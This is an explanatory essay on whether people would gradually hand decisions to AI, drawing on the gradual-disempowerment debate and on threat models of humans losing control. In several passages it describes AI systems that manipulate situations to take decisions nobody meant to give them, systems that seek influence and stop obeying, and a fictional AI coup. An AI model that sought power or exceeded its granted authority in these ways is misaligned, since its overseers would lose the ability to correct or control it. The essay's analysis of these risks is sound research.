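# Would people hand decisions to AI out of laziness, and could an AI-run world stay benign without coercion?

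## What it means to hand decisions to AI, and where the question comes from

Delegation means letting someone or something else make a decision that one could have made oneself. Patients let doctors choose their drugs, savers let fund managers choose their shares, and voters let representatives make laws. People now delegate to AI systems too, at first for the wording of a letter and more recently for whole pieces of work that the system plans and carries out by itself. If this goes on, AI systems could end up doing much of the planning and governing of a society without seizing power, because people and institutions kept passing decisions to them. Writers on AI disagree about whether people would do that, what would drive them to it, and whether the result would be a disaster or an improvement.

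### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

The larger cases are usually called handoffs, in which people give AI systems a position of trust, of decision-making, or both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, separated the two in March 2026, and the essay *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* builds on that distinction. In a decision-handoff, AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if a person still formally approves them. In a trust-handoff, AI systems could choose to do grave harm, and people rely on them not to.

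People can hand off both decisions and trust on a small scale. Suppose a programmer is building a web shop with an AI coding assistant. At first she reads each suggestion and disputes some of them. After a month she types in the goal and accepts whatever comes back unless it looks absurd at a glance. She has handed off decisions about how the shop stores its orders and how its parts fit together. If the assistant is good enough to hide a security hole that she would miss, she has also handed off trust. This depends on the assistant's skill and her ability to check its work, not on how she feels about it. A clumsy assistant could make all her decisions without putting her at its mercy, because she would notice any sabotage.

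An AI system might deserve trust and still be a poor choice for making decisions. A charity's board can meet a candidate for chief executive who would never lie to it and would leave the day it asked, but who is much more willing to take risks than the board is. The board might regret appointing this person even though it need not fear that they would seize control.

It seems better to treat trust-handoff as a matter of degree than as something that happens at a single moment. A company's employees could ruin it if they all acted together, and its shareholders spend little time watching them, yet hardly anyone would say the shareholders have handed off trust. Wages, law and the difficulty of organising everyone make such a betrayal unlikely. With AI, the degree of handoff likewise depends greatly on how much checking remains, and on whether one system could do the harm alone or many separate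 ones would have to act together.

Handoffs also differ in scale, from one person to a company, a government or all of humanity. They differ in scope too. An AI company might let its systems direct research but leave relations with governments to its human managers. Some handoffs are easy to reverse and others are not. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* uses the word "handback" for the return of decisions to people, which AI systems might initiate if they judged the handoff a mistake. Handoffs also vary in transparency, from those the public knows about to those only a few engineers have noticed.

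### A budget office in four stages

A hypothetical city of 300,000 people has twelve analysts in its budget office. In the first year, people make all the important decisions and an AI system drafts the documents. The director decides to close a $4 million budget gap by trimming library hours and postponing a fire station. The system then produces the tables and the memo to the council, and the analysts check the sums.

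By the third year the system advises the director. It forecasts tax receipts, sets out three ways to close the gap and recommends one. She makes the choice, sometimes against the recommendation, but she sees only the options the system included. Someone who bases every decision on briefings written by an AI may have less control than she appears to have.

In the fifth year, the staff approve the AI's recommendations without reading them. The recommendations have turned out well so often that questioning them feels like a waste of time, and there are now two hundred transfers and contracts a week to sign. The council's rules still require a human signature and every transfer carries one, so formally nothing has changed since the third year. In practice, the staff have handed the decisions to the AI without any vote or announcement.

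Programmers already behave a little like this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of the prompts in which it asks permission to take an action. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, and Anthropic published the figure while arguing for an automated check in place of the prompts. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The analysts, too, might approve the transfers with little scrutiny but still argue over the outline of next year's budget, in which case they would be handing over only some of their decisions.

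In the eighth year the AI runs the budget. The council has dropped the signature rule, which by then only delayed payments. The system bargains with suppliers and moves money between departments as needs change, and the council receives a quarterly report.

In the first year, when people still made every budget decision, the city was already relying on the system's good behaviour if the system also maintained the payment software and no analyst could have spotted a diverted payment. The stages of handing over decisions are also harder to recognise while living through them than in a story. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 software developers who use coding agents, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) first tried to ask about autonomy with an existing ladder of five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Pilot participants found the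 options slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers used a simple scale from close supervision to independent work instead.

### What "laziness" runs together

The office might move from one stage to the next out of laziness, but that word covers three motives that call for different remedies.

One is the wish to save effort. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers used agents to offload tedious or repetitive work, and half hoped the agents would make their work less mentally demanding. The most common reason, at 80%, was to finish tasks faster, but developers could have wanted speed to go home early, to get more done, or to keep up with their team. The respondents were volunteers who already used agents, so the survey doesn't measure how common these reasons are among people in general. 51% also said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem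 deeply or practise a skill.

People also delegate to get better results, which can be rational even when the delegate's aims differ slightly from their own. For example, they hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) model the choice as a balance between how accurate an agent's beliefs are, how close its values are to those of the person delegating, and its reach, meaning the options and problems open to it. Their simplest example can be applied to the budget office. The director must bet on whether tax receipts will rise or fall. She gains 1 if she is right, loses 1 if she is wrong, and thinks the two outcomes equally likely, so the expected value of choosing herself is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. The AI system has the same goals and is better informed. If receipts are going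 to rise, it gives a rise an 80% probability; if they are going to fall, it gives a fall a 90% probability. It therefore bets correctly in both cases, and delegating has an expected value of 1.

That argument supports delegating one decision. The conditions for delegation to be the better choice in every possible decision are far stricter. Even if the system shares her values, the director must "totally trust" its beliefs, which means that whenever she learns that it expects some quantity X to be at least t, she must expect at least t as well. In symbols, E_d(X | E_a(X) ≥ t) ≥ t for every X and t, where E_d is the director's expectation and E_a the system's. If their values may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove that she also needs near-perfect agreement between its preferences and her own, once she knows what it believes and wants. The proofs assume that both parties are ideally rational.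 Budget directors and AI systems are not, but Herrmann and colleagues think that messier agents would make broad delegation harder to justify.

The gap between the two results matters for any account of gradual handover. A city could have a good reason to delegate each of forty functions to AI but not all forty together, because it judged each one assuming that its staff would keep running the rest.

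Competition from rivals who delegate also pushes people to hand decisions to AI. Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control, and its *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues, without mentioning idleness, that as the systems improve it becomes "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" not to defer to them on more and more decisions. Suppose the neighbouring city lets an AI run its finances, borrows more cheaply as a result and cuts its business taxes. Firms will move there even if the director distrusts the whole arrangement and has twelve analysts who would happily read every page.

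These cases differ in what the city loses by refusing to delegate. If the staff sign without reading because reading is dull, the director can order them to read, and the city has to pay overtime and put up with some grumbling. If the AI budgets better, refusing it means a worse budget, which a city might accept to keep its own judgment. If the city faces a competitor, refusing loses it its tax base and doesn't stop the handover elsewhere. Only an agreement among the cities, or a law above them, would do that. So if people delegate mostly out of laziness, better habits and sensible rules might be enough to check it, whereas being conscientious wouldn't protect a city from competition.

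However, the motives soon overlap. An office that delegates to save effort will eventually ask why it pays twelve analysts, and once it has only three, they can't read everything themselves even if they work overtime. Refusing to delegate is easy early on but may become harder as the staff shrinks.

### Where the idea comes from

Science fiction imagined people ceding power to AI well before AI could take on many decisions. In the Polity novels of the British writer Neal Asher, AIs rule a prosperous interstellar society after taking power in what its citizens call the Quiet War. The essay *Quiet War* (2026) quotes a passage from one of the novels, *Brass Man*, in which the AIs slowly usurp political and military power. According to the passage, the population already despised its human leaders and soon noticed that the AIs ran everything better, and comfortable people are hard to rouse to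 revolution. The essay presents this as a fair likeness of the present, in which authority gradually passes to automated systems because they are convenient, and nobody in particular is to blame.

Asher's own summary of the Quiet War, in *The ever expanding polity* (2020), is less gentle. The AIs decide that enough is enough and "firmly take over" in a "relatively bloodless coup". They act on their own initiative and people fail to resist, so the Quiet War lies somewhere between a handoff and a forceful takeover. In a forceful takeover, AI systems take power against people's wishes by violence, threats or other unlawful means. Real cases might well be as hard to classify.

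Paul Christiano, a researcher on making AI systems do what people want, gave an early non-fictional version in 2014. His essay *Three impacts of machine intelligence* predicted faster growth and falling wages, and added a more speculative third impact, that human values might stop being the only ones that shape the future. He argued that people would find it harder and harder to control directly what happens once machines do nearly all productive work, including management and investment. This was mainly because some minority of 7 billion humans would have to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and later 70 trillion. That is a thousand workers for every person alive, then ten thousand, and even more per manager, which is too many to manage however diligent people are. Christiano also thought that most people would not much care whether machines with alien values came to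 hold resources. Yet he considered this third impact the one that coordination was most likely to prevent.

By 2019 he had a darker and more detailed account. *What failure looks like* describes a world that hands its affairs to systems that are very good at hitting measurable targets, such as reported crime or profit, while the targets drift away from what people wanted from them. People do get richer for a while, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Some states slow the handover and fall behind economically and militarily, so the competitive motive also applies between nations. The second half of the essay is about systems that seek influence for themselves and may one day stop obeying. That goes beyond delegation, although such systems would have reached positions of influence through delegation.

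The research group AI Impacts later reduced the common core to a few lines. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, starts from the thought that human drivers may soon be a rare and inferior way to control a car, and extends it to human judgment in general:

1. AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
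2. People will therefore probably allocate most decisions to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will also often be able to make decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they can manipulate the situation.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. If humans do not control the future, it will be bad by human values.

The argument can start from AI's superior judgment, but AI Impacts notes that lower cost or greater speed might also be enough, so a budget office could hand its work to a system no wiser than its analysts. The argument can be made without the step about manipulation, which, unlike the other steps, describes AI systems taking decisions rather than people giving them away.

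The counterargument on the same page is that people already own software that is far better than they are at its task and makes many "decisions" while carrying out their will, yet they do not generally seem to lose power by owning it. A navigation program picks every turn, and the driver still arrives where she wanted to go. This weakens the inference that an AI making most decisions would control the future. It is less clear how far the argument extends, because the driver chose the destination, while by the eighth year the AI in the budget office is in effect choosing the goals too.

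Those who accept the argument expect voluntary delegation to end in catastrophe, as humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step. They call this process gradual disempowerment. Others reply that people would stay in charge as long as machines followed their instructions, however many decisions the machines made. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, grants that humans would no longer make most of the important decisions but argues that this would be good, because well-tested AIs could decide more wisely, more virtuously and faster. Some hold that even a kind AI ruler would leave people unfree, because the ruler could interfere in their choices whenever it liked.

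## The view that unforced delegation would end in catastrophe

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the most detailed case that humanity could lose control of its future without anyone seizing it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do because these systems have needed people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and a custom dies out if nobody passes it on. If AI systems come to fill these roles more cheaply or better, they expect economies, states and cultures to drift away from what people want, until people can no longer steer them or rely on them for a living. They published a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

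### Why it matters to be needed

People influence large systems explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people also influence these systems implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought to run. This implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

Suppose a city council considers cutting its refuse collectors' pay by a third. The collectors can vote against the council at the next election, but they are a few hundred voters among many thousands. They can also quit, and rubbish would pile up in the streets within a week. The councillors know this and drop the idea before anyone makes a threat. Once machines collect the rubbish, the collectors still have their votes, but the council has nothing else to fear from them.

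David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the six, told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He pointed out that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. He would be less scared of a government of machines that still needed people than of a human government that didn't.

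But being needed has often done little to protect people. Plantation owners needed the people they enslaved. Duvenaud's full claim is narrower and holds up better against this objection. He argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three hundred years because freedom, private property and self-determination were the most effective way to produce growth. If so, people gained from being needed for work they do best when they are free and educated, while being needed for cruder work did little more than keep them alive. AI might then do political damage well before it could replace everyone. A state that no longer needed engineers and accountants, but still needed warehouse workers, might have little reason to pay for universities or tolerate a free press.

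### The economy

Most people live on their wages, and their spending helps decide what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues expect this income and influence to shrink together. A company that can get its accounts or designs done more cheaply by AI will do so, or lose business to one that does. Displaced workers look for other jobs, but AI is improving at those too. As wages fall, households make up a smaller share of spending, and companies focus more on other buyers, such as governments and other companies.

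People could become richer while this happened. Suppose households account for 60 of the 100 units spent in an economy each year. AI then makes the economy ten times as large, and households, now living on dividends and benefits, spend twice as much as before. They now spend 120 units out of 1,000, so their share has dropped from 60% to 12%. A company deciding what to develop next would focus mainly on the buyers who spend the other 88%.

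Many economists would object that jobs won't run out. By the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, so there should always be some wage at which a person is worth hiring. Duvenaud accepts the principle but thinks the trouble of employing people could outweigh what they add. He notes that, legality aside, nobody wants to hire twelve-year-olds even for a dollar an hour. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that machines might do the work for less than it costs to feed a person. If AI systems sped up office work enough, even an unpaid human could be a net loss, because the systems would have to wait for her and then correct her mistakes.

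People could do without wages if they owned the machines. This is the weakest point in the economic argument, and Duvenaud concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why human owners wouldn't go on collecting at least a small rent forever. He compares them to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had political connections but, he says, mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Others might similarly stop respecting the property rights of human shareholders who neither ran nor understood the machine economy. But many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations after the first factories opened, and a small rent from an enormous economy could be a fortune. The comparison is better evidence that owners can lose control of events than that they end up destitute.

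### The state

A state that depends on its population for money, soldiers and officials has reasons to keep people healthy, schooled and fairly content. AI could replace people as the source of all three, starting with money. Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year, 80 billion of it from people's wages and purchases. A policy that makes people a tenth less productive costs the treasury about 8 billion. If AI companies' profits later supply 95 of every 100 billion, the same policy costs half a billion, and the government might have little financial reason to avoid it.

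Oil states give some idea of what could follow. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future government living on AI revenue to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It argues that these states have little incentive to look after their people because they earn most of their income from oil. It also says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is plainly untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Duvenaud is more careful about Saudi Arabia, describing a well-connected class with comfortable make-work jobs and very little freedom to act politically. These cases suggest that governments that don't need their citizens' taxes may deny them power, though some still pay them generously.

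Norway found oil too and remained a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions, which is encouraging for countries that have them now. However, most working-age Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its people.

Automated armies would remove another check. A general who plans a coup today has to win over many soldiers, who may refuse. With a robot army, Duvenaud says, administrator access to the system could be enough. He thinks the most likely course is a period of gradual disempowerment followed by a faster seizure of power, such as a coup. The paper makes the more surprising claim that people could end up equally powerless without a coup.

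Elections might continue throughout. Duvenaud expects politicians to rely on AI advisers and, for a time, to represent voters better as a result. He also expects candidates to promise to protect jobs and keep humans in the loop, then find they have no workable way to slow automation. People who live on a state income can improve their position only by pressing for a larger one, so many become something like full-time activists. To the government, a population that once paid for the state is now an expense and a source of political instability. Governments that find ways to reduce the population's influence would have an easier time.

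### Culture

People have so far made culture, passed it on and chosen what to keep. That has limited how harmful it could become, since groups with ruinous customs tended to die out or adopt the customs of others. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, by his account, rejected violence and sex. Tom Davidson, a critic of other parts of the argument, grants in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that cultural evolution has only taken forms that keep people economically productive, and thus alive.

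AI could loosen this limit in stages. First, it makes songs, news and companionship cheaper and better suited to each person, and human creators lose part of their audience. People then spend more of their day talking to AI systems and pick up opinions and manners from them. Later, AI systems exchange ideas mostly with one another. Ideas that are bad for people could then spread, because their spread would no longer depend on people surviving to repeat them.

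The online video market already produces things that hardly anyone wants on reflection. Viewers regret the hours they spend on clickbait. Its producers know what they are making, but they lose their audience if they switch to long educational films. Duvenaud argues that giving each producer an obedient AI would help them all make more effective clickbait, because the market would still reward it.

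The change could begin while people still nominally do the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, argues that before people compete with independent AI systems, they will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the humans in those teams let the assistant's values influence their work, and the teams are faster than people working alone, important work could drift away from human values even though a person still signs every piece of it.

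### Why nobody has to seize power

None of these steps requires an AI that wants power. Even if every system followed its owner's instructions faithfully, the owners would still compete for sales, votes or military strength in ways that leave the rest of humanity with less influence. No one has to use force, because customers buy from the cheaper company and patients choose the surgeon with the better record. Duvenaud expects that letting a human operate will one day look as reckless as letting a surgeon's visiting child do it. He says people could lose influence this way even if everyone in the civilisation loved humans and preferred to empower them.

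Laziness might speed up the handover of decisions to AI, but competition is the main cause, as in the case of the neighbouring city that let an AI run its finances. Kulveit and colleagues write that decision-makers at all levels will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

Critics reply that obedient AIs would warn people of the danger and help them agree on limits. Duvenaud himself calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that people can always avert a disaster they see coming. Many people saw the First World War coming, and some of their attempts to prepare for it made it more likely. Similarly, employees of large companies watch their companies grow more bureaucratic and know how it happens, but they rarely manage to stop it.

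### How each failure blocks the repair of the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to fix an economy that has gone wrong is harder than it looks, because problems in one system spread to others, including the state.

Suppose wages have collapsed in a country and most voters want a heavy tax on AI companies to pay everyone an income. The companies are richer than ever and can spend some of their money on lobbying. The government depends on them for revenue and worries that they will move abroad. Voters might insist anyway, but they now form many of their opinions by talking to AI systems that the same companies run. If they try to change the culture first, say by boycotting those systems in favour of human writers and advisers, they have little money to support the alternatives. They could also strike, but production would continue without them.

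Companies don't have to plan any of this together. A firm that lobbies against one tax and advertises one product is behaving as firms do now. The difference is that in the past, workers who organised against powerful companies could stop the factories, and their governments needed the output.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and calls culture "the entry point" of the spiral, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It argues that distorted culture distorts politics, which leads to poor regulation and still faster adoption of AI. It says that social media algorithms have already demonstrated the mechanism by radicalising politics and shifting elections. Researchers dispute how large those effects were, so it seems too strong to treat them as demonstrated. The spiral could also start in the economy, since companies can replace workers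 to cut costs long before anyone's values have changed.

### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways civilisation could fail, defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic means of restoring it. They could still be numerous and prosperous. Judging how bad that would be involves deciding which kinds of influence matter, so two people could agree on every prediction here and disagree about whether the outcome is a catastrophe.

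Actual deaths would come later. Duvenaud thinks the average person might do very well at first, perhaps for a long time, as goods and services become cheap. People would live in something like luxury apartments while the machine economy grew around them. The danger comes when that economy has doubled so many times that land, energy or another basic resource is scarce again.

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and very roughly 80,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth's surface. Energy use would have to double about twelve times to match that, since 20 × 2¹² is about 82,000. This would take several centuries at the recent pace of growth, but 24 years for a machine economy whose energy use doubled every two years.

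By then, an acre that supports one family might also support millions of digital minds. Duvenaud imagines that the rest of society would come to see the family's use of it as "criminally decadent". The family could lose the land without anyone attacking them. Property taxes already push some old people out of houses larger than they need, and a tax based on the land's value to machines could push everyone out of their homes. People whose incomes rose more slowly than the price of land and energy would eventually be unable to afford either.

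Wiblin objected to Duvenaud that space contains so much more land and energy than the Earth that leaving people half the planet would sacrifice almost nothing, and surely someone would have agreed to that by then. Duvenaud answered by asking who would make the deal. He compared people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government could fence off the forest and keep its promise, but if the city grows plot by plot, there is always somebody next to the trees who wants a little more room. His argument for extinction assumes that competition lasts for a very long time and that no state or group of states can enforce a boundary, which is a much stronger assumption than any needed to explain falling wages. Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than Duvenaud. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he thinks it unlikely that humans would survive such a loss of control for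 long.

### Shell games and flinches

In February 2025 Kulveit published a companion essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, about the conversations he had while working on the argument. He was used to people disagreeing with it, but he was more struck by how regularly they avoided it.

One way is to move the problem to a part of the system that nobody is examining at that moment. For instance, someone who hears that AI will take over most paid work might reply that governments will redistribute the profits. If asked why governments would keep doing so when they no longer need the recipients, they might say that voters will insist. If asked what will shape voters' opinions, they might mention a healthy public culture, and if asked what will keep culture healthy, they might go back to people having money and free time. Each answer sounds reasonable by itself but relies on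 some other system having stayed under human influence.

A flinch is less deliberate. People follow the reasoning until it becomes uncomfortable, and then their attention drifts. They might accept that human labour could lose its value and that political power has tended to follow economic value, and then start talking about how everyone will spend their leisure.

Kulveit also describes people who leave the problem to future AI. They reason that if we can build systems that are smarter than we are and do what we ask, we can ask them how to fix society. They may turn out to be right, but this approach postpones the work until AI systems already have a great deal of influence, and it relies on the people with the most capable systems asking them to protect everyone else's power.

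The essay draws on Kulveit's own conversations, so it can't show how common these reactions are. Even if people often avoid the argument, that doesn't make it true. The essay also risks dismissing good replies as evasions. Someone who says that the state will redistribute profits is playing a shell game only if they can't explain what would keep the state responsive. If they can point to a constitution that courts enforce, or to shares in AI companies that citizens own and cannot sell, they have answered part of the argument.

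### What would count against the argument

The premise that systems served people because the systems needed them generalises from a mixed historical record. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, whom few employers need. A defender can reply that pensioners vote in states that still depend on workers, and that those workers expect to grow old themselves. Better counterevidence would be a population that kept real political power for several generations while contributing next to nothing to its state's income or defence. Such a population is hard to find, but it is also hard to find one that had a long-established democracy before it stopped contributing.

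The claim that AI will outcompete people in almost every role is a prediction, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A lasting plateau would count against the prediction, though there has been no sign of one so far. A large and growing market for work that customers prefer people to do would also count against it. Chess players still draw crowds decades after computers overtook them, but only a small number make a living from the game. Demand for human work would be a serious reason for comfort only if wages held up across whole economies well after machines could do most of the jobs.

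The claim that resisters will be displaced mixes history with prediction, and it fits companies better than countries. Companies that fall far behind go bankrupt, but states can lag for a long time. North Korea, Duvenaud's own example of a government that its people would have replaced if they could, has lasted since 1948 despite being much poorer than South Korea. If a democracy could limit AI, accept slower growth and still defend itself for decades, then competition leaves countries more choice than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. A military gap that opened within a few years would remove that choice.

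No state yet draws most of its revenue from AI, so the idea that such states would neglect their citizens is still a forecast, based on an analogy with states that depend on oil. The forecast would be weakened if governments kept extending rights and services as their AI revenue grew. The claim that the systems will block one another's repair would be weakened if a country managed to tax and restrain its AI companies after they had become dominant. Earlier labour and competition laws are encouraging precedents, but legislators passed them when workers could still halt production.

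The step to extinction has the least evidence. Duvenaud calls this part "all very fuzzy and far into the future". An enforceable agreement that reserved land and energy for people would do much to prevent extinction, even if every earlier step happened.

### What the researchers propose

Kulveit and colleagues want to start by measuring people's loss of influence while it is still small. Governments and researchers could track how much of the economy AI controls compared with people, how much it shapes what people read and watch, and how much of the drafting of laws and running of public services it does. Without such figures, a country might not find out how little influence its people had until they tried to use it.

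They also discuss ways to limit the influence of AI, such as requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting the assets that AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to support people's participation in the economy. A country that adopts these measures alone may fall behind, and that risk drives the whole argument. To strengthen people's influence, the researchers suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that could argue for a person's interests faster than any person could. Finally, they call for research on how to keep whole societies, not just single AI systems, in line with what people want.

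*Position: Token Taxes* argues that governments must tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. But a state that taxes AI heavily comes to depend on AI revenue, which is what frees it from depending on its citizens. The tax would protect people only if something else, such as a constitutional right to the proceeds, stopped later governments from keeping the money.

Kulveit and colleagues don't present any of this as a solution. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment", and Mowshowitz agrees, saying that all the known options seem horrible. Duvenaud suspects that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, which also frightens him because the world could get stuck with the wrong arrangement. He expects AI to make agreements easier to reach and enforce as people's influence declines, so much depends on whether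 people reach one while they still have bargaining power. In the good outcome he imagines, people have handed most decisions to AI systems and, if the systems ever ask, approve of how they have run things.

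## The view that people would stay in charge as long as AIs do what they are told

Tom Davidson accepts much of what Kulveit and colleagues predict. In his 2025 notes responding to them, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he expects wages to vanish and people to do almost none of the work or decision-making, but he doubts that all of humanity would lose its power as a result. If AI systems are aligned, meaning that they do what the people they serve want, then somebody still owns them, sets their goals and spends what they earn. Similarly, a landlord who uses a letting agent still receives the rent even though she no longer chooses the tenants.

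Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research took a similar view in a comment on the original paper. He doubted that people would lose control if developers could make each AI system loyal to a particular person or group at little extra cost. Another commenter compared a fully obedient AI to prosthetic legs, which extend what their user can do, rather than to a sedan chair, whose passenger depends on the bearers.

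### Who gets the money when wages vanish

People get income from owning companies, land and machines as well as from work. Davidson argues that if AI systems earn nothing for themselves, their owners get everything they produce.

A hypothetical country has 100 people and a total income of 100 units a year. Wages account for 60 units, which everyone shares equally. The other 40 are profits, which go to the ten people who own all the capital. AI then takes over every job, and output rises to 500 units.

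| Income per year | Before AI | After AI, no tax | After AI, 20% tax shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 people together | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Each of the 10 owners | 4.6 | 50 | 41 |
| Each of the 90 others | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

Total human income has grown fivefold, although nobody earns a wage. Before AI, an owner received almost eight times as much as a non-owner. After AI, the ninety non-owners receive nothing without a tax. The 20% tax leaves them better off than when they worked, but an owner then receives 41 times as much as a non-owner.

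AI systems might earn wages too, but Davidson gives two reasons why people could still keep most of the money. Companies can run more copies of an AI system whenever they build more computers, so competition among the copies could push their pay down to what it costs to run them, leaving them nothing to save. If their pay stayed well above that level, the state could take more than half of it in tax. For example, if AIs earned 200 of the 500 units, a 60% tax on those wages would raise 120, or 1.2 for each person, twice the old human wage.

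He also sees no competitive reason to let AI systems own capital. An owner can tell her AIs to make as much money as possible, never check on them, and keep the profits. This seems to be the best part of his economic case, because competition may force people to trust AIs with decisions, but it doesn't obviously force people to give up ownership.

But taxation and ownership both depend on the state. Kulveit replied that people would rely more on the state once they lived on dividends and benefits. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on courts and police. Duvenaud answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. He added that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so even excellent financial advice wouldn't have got them a stake. Davidson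 took this as a reason to expect economic power to concentrate among those who could invest.

His own remedy is for the state to give everyone money from AI taxes, make them invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on the state deciding each year to redistribute. A later government could still repeal the scheme, but would probably find it harder to confiscate people's investments than to cut a benefit.

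Kulveit also pointed out that an institution can collect money in someone's name without giving them any say over it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. The king could then influence the taxes and spend the proceeds, and now he mostly can't. Another commenter objected that English kings did not give up their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up what remained with those examples in mind. The history therefore shows that a title can survive for centuries after the power has gone, but not that owners would lose power without a fight.

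Davidson extended the argument from money to culture. He argued that AI systems may produce most songs and news, but if humans have most of the money, producers will have to please them. He added that people who get hooked on harmful content will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who flourish. Kulveit replied that Davidson was treating people's tastes as given, when culture largely creates them. He claimed that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, even though Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson answered that humans would own the AIs that make culture. But the video producers in Duvenaud's clickbait example own their channels too, and they still make things their viewers regret watching.

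### Advisers that tell the truth

Davidson argues that owners need not lose everything through ignorance, because anyone able to build aligned AI could also build truthful assistants with superhuman abilities. Investors could ask these assistants where to put their money, and voters could have an AI that actively represented their political interests. Political leaders and the heads of AI companies would learn well in advance if their policies were going to make them lose power.

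He finds it hard to see how these leaders could then fail to save themselves. Perhaps dozens of people control the few countries and companies that matter most. They would deal with one another repeatedly, so a leader who broke an agreement one year would have to expect retaliation the next. This is an iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which selfish players can sustain cooperation. If the leaders failed to agree, Davidson suggests, they could sit in bunkers while their AIs competed and take control of the winnings later.

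Greenblatt makes the same argument about organisations. Before changing how its company is run, a board could ask an AI what would follow. If the AI answered that people would lose all control, the board would choose something else. He calls giving an AI charge of an organisation, with no human able to overrule it, a "crazily disempowering move", and expects most people in power to be too shrewd to make it. Wanting to keep their own positions is reason enough to avoid it, even if they aren't public-spirited.

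But leaders already ignore good advice. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes proposes, half-seriously, a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": an AI that satisfies foolish people's preferences won't make them wise. His example is Hugo Chávez, who could have asked the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela and either didn't ask or didn't listen. This is evidence against the hope that good advisers would produce good policy. It is weaker evidence against Davidson's narrower claim, because the price controls hurt Venezuelans without removing Chávez from office, and a ruler who dismisses warnings about the economy might still listen carefully to a warning about a coup.

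### What the AI is loyal to

Kulveit thinks much of the dispute comes from different meanings of "aligned". If an aligned AI is one that does what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, he agrees that people would lose their influence only if alignment failed or a few people took power. But if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, he thinks humanity could lose its influence anyway.

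He expects AI systems that work for institutions to be loyal to the institutions. If the American government's systems served the state in general, officials would end up approving whatever the systems produced, like the staff in the fifth year of the budget office. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would be turning into a dictatorship, and other people would resist. Davidson asked why officials in the first case wouldn't notice the problem and change the systems' goals, or why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. Much would depend on who could rewrite the goals. A parliament that could rewrite them by a simple vote would be in a far better position than one that needed the consent of the agencies the AI was running.

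Another co-author of the original paper argued that people who insist on control would lose to competitors who don't. In his thought experiment, two teams of humans and AIs compete, and whichever is more powerful after a week survives. The people in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in team B give the same instruction but insist on staying in charge. He predicts that team A will survive, but that its humans will no longer be in power.

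Greenblatt replied that B's AI could seek power just as A's does and let the humans decide how to use whatever it gains. Keeping them alive would be cheap, since by his estimate feeding everyone on Earth costs about 1% of world output today. B would therefore lose almost nothing by keeping its humans in charge.

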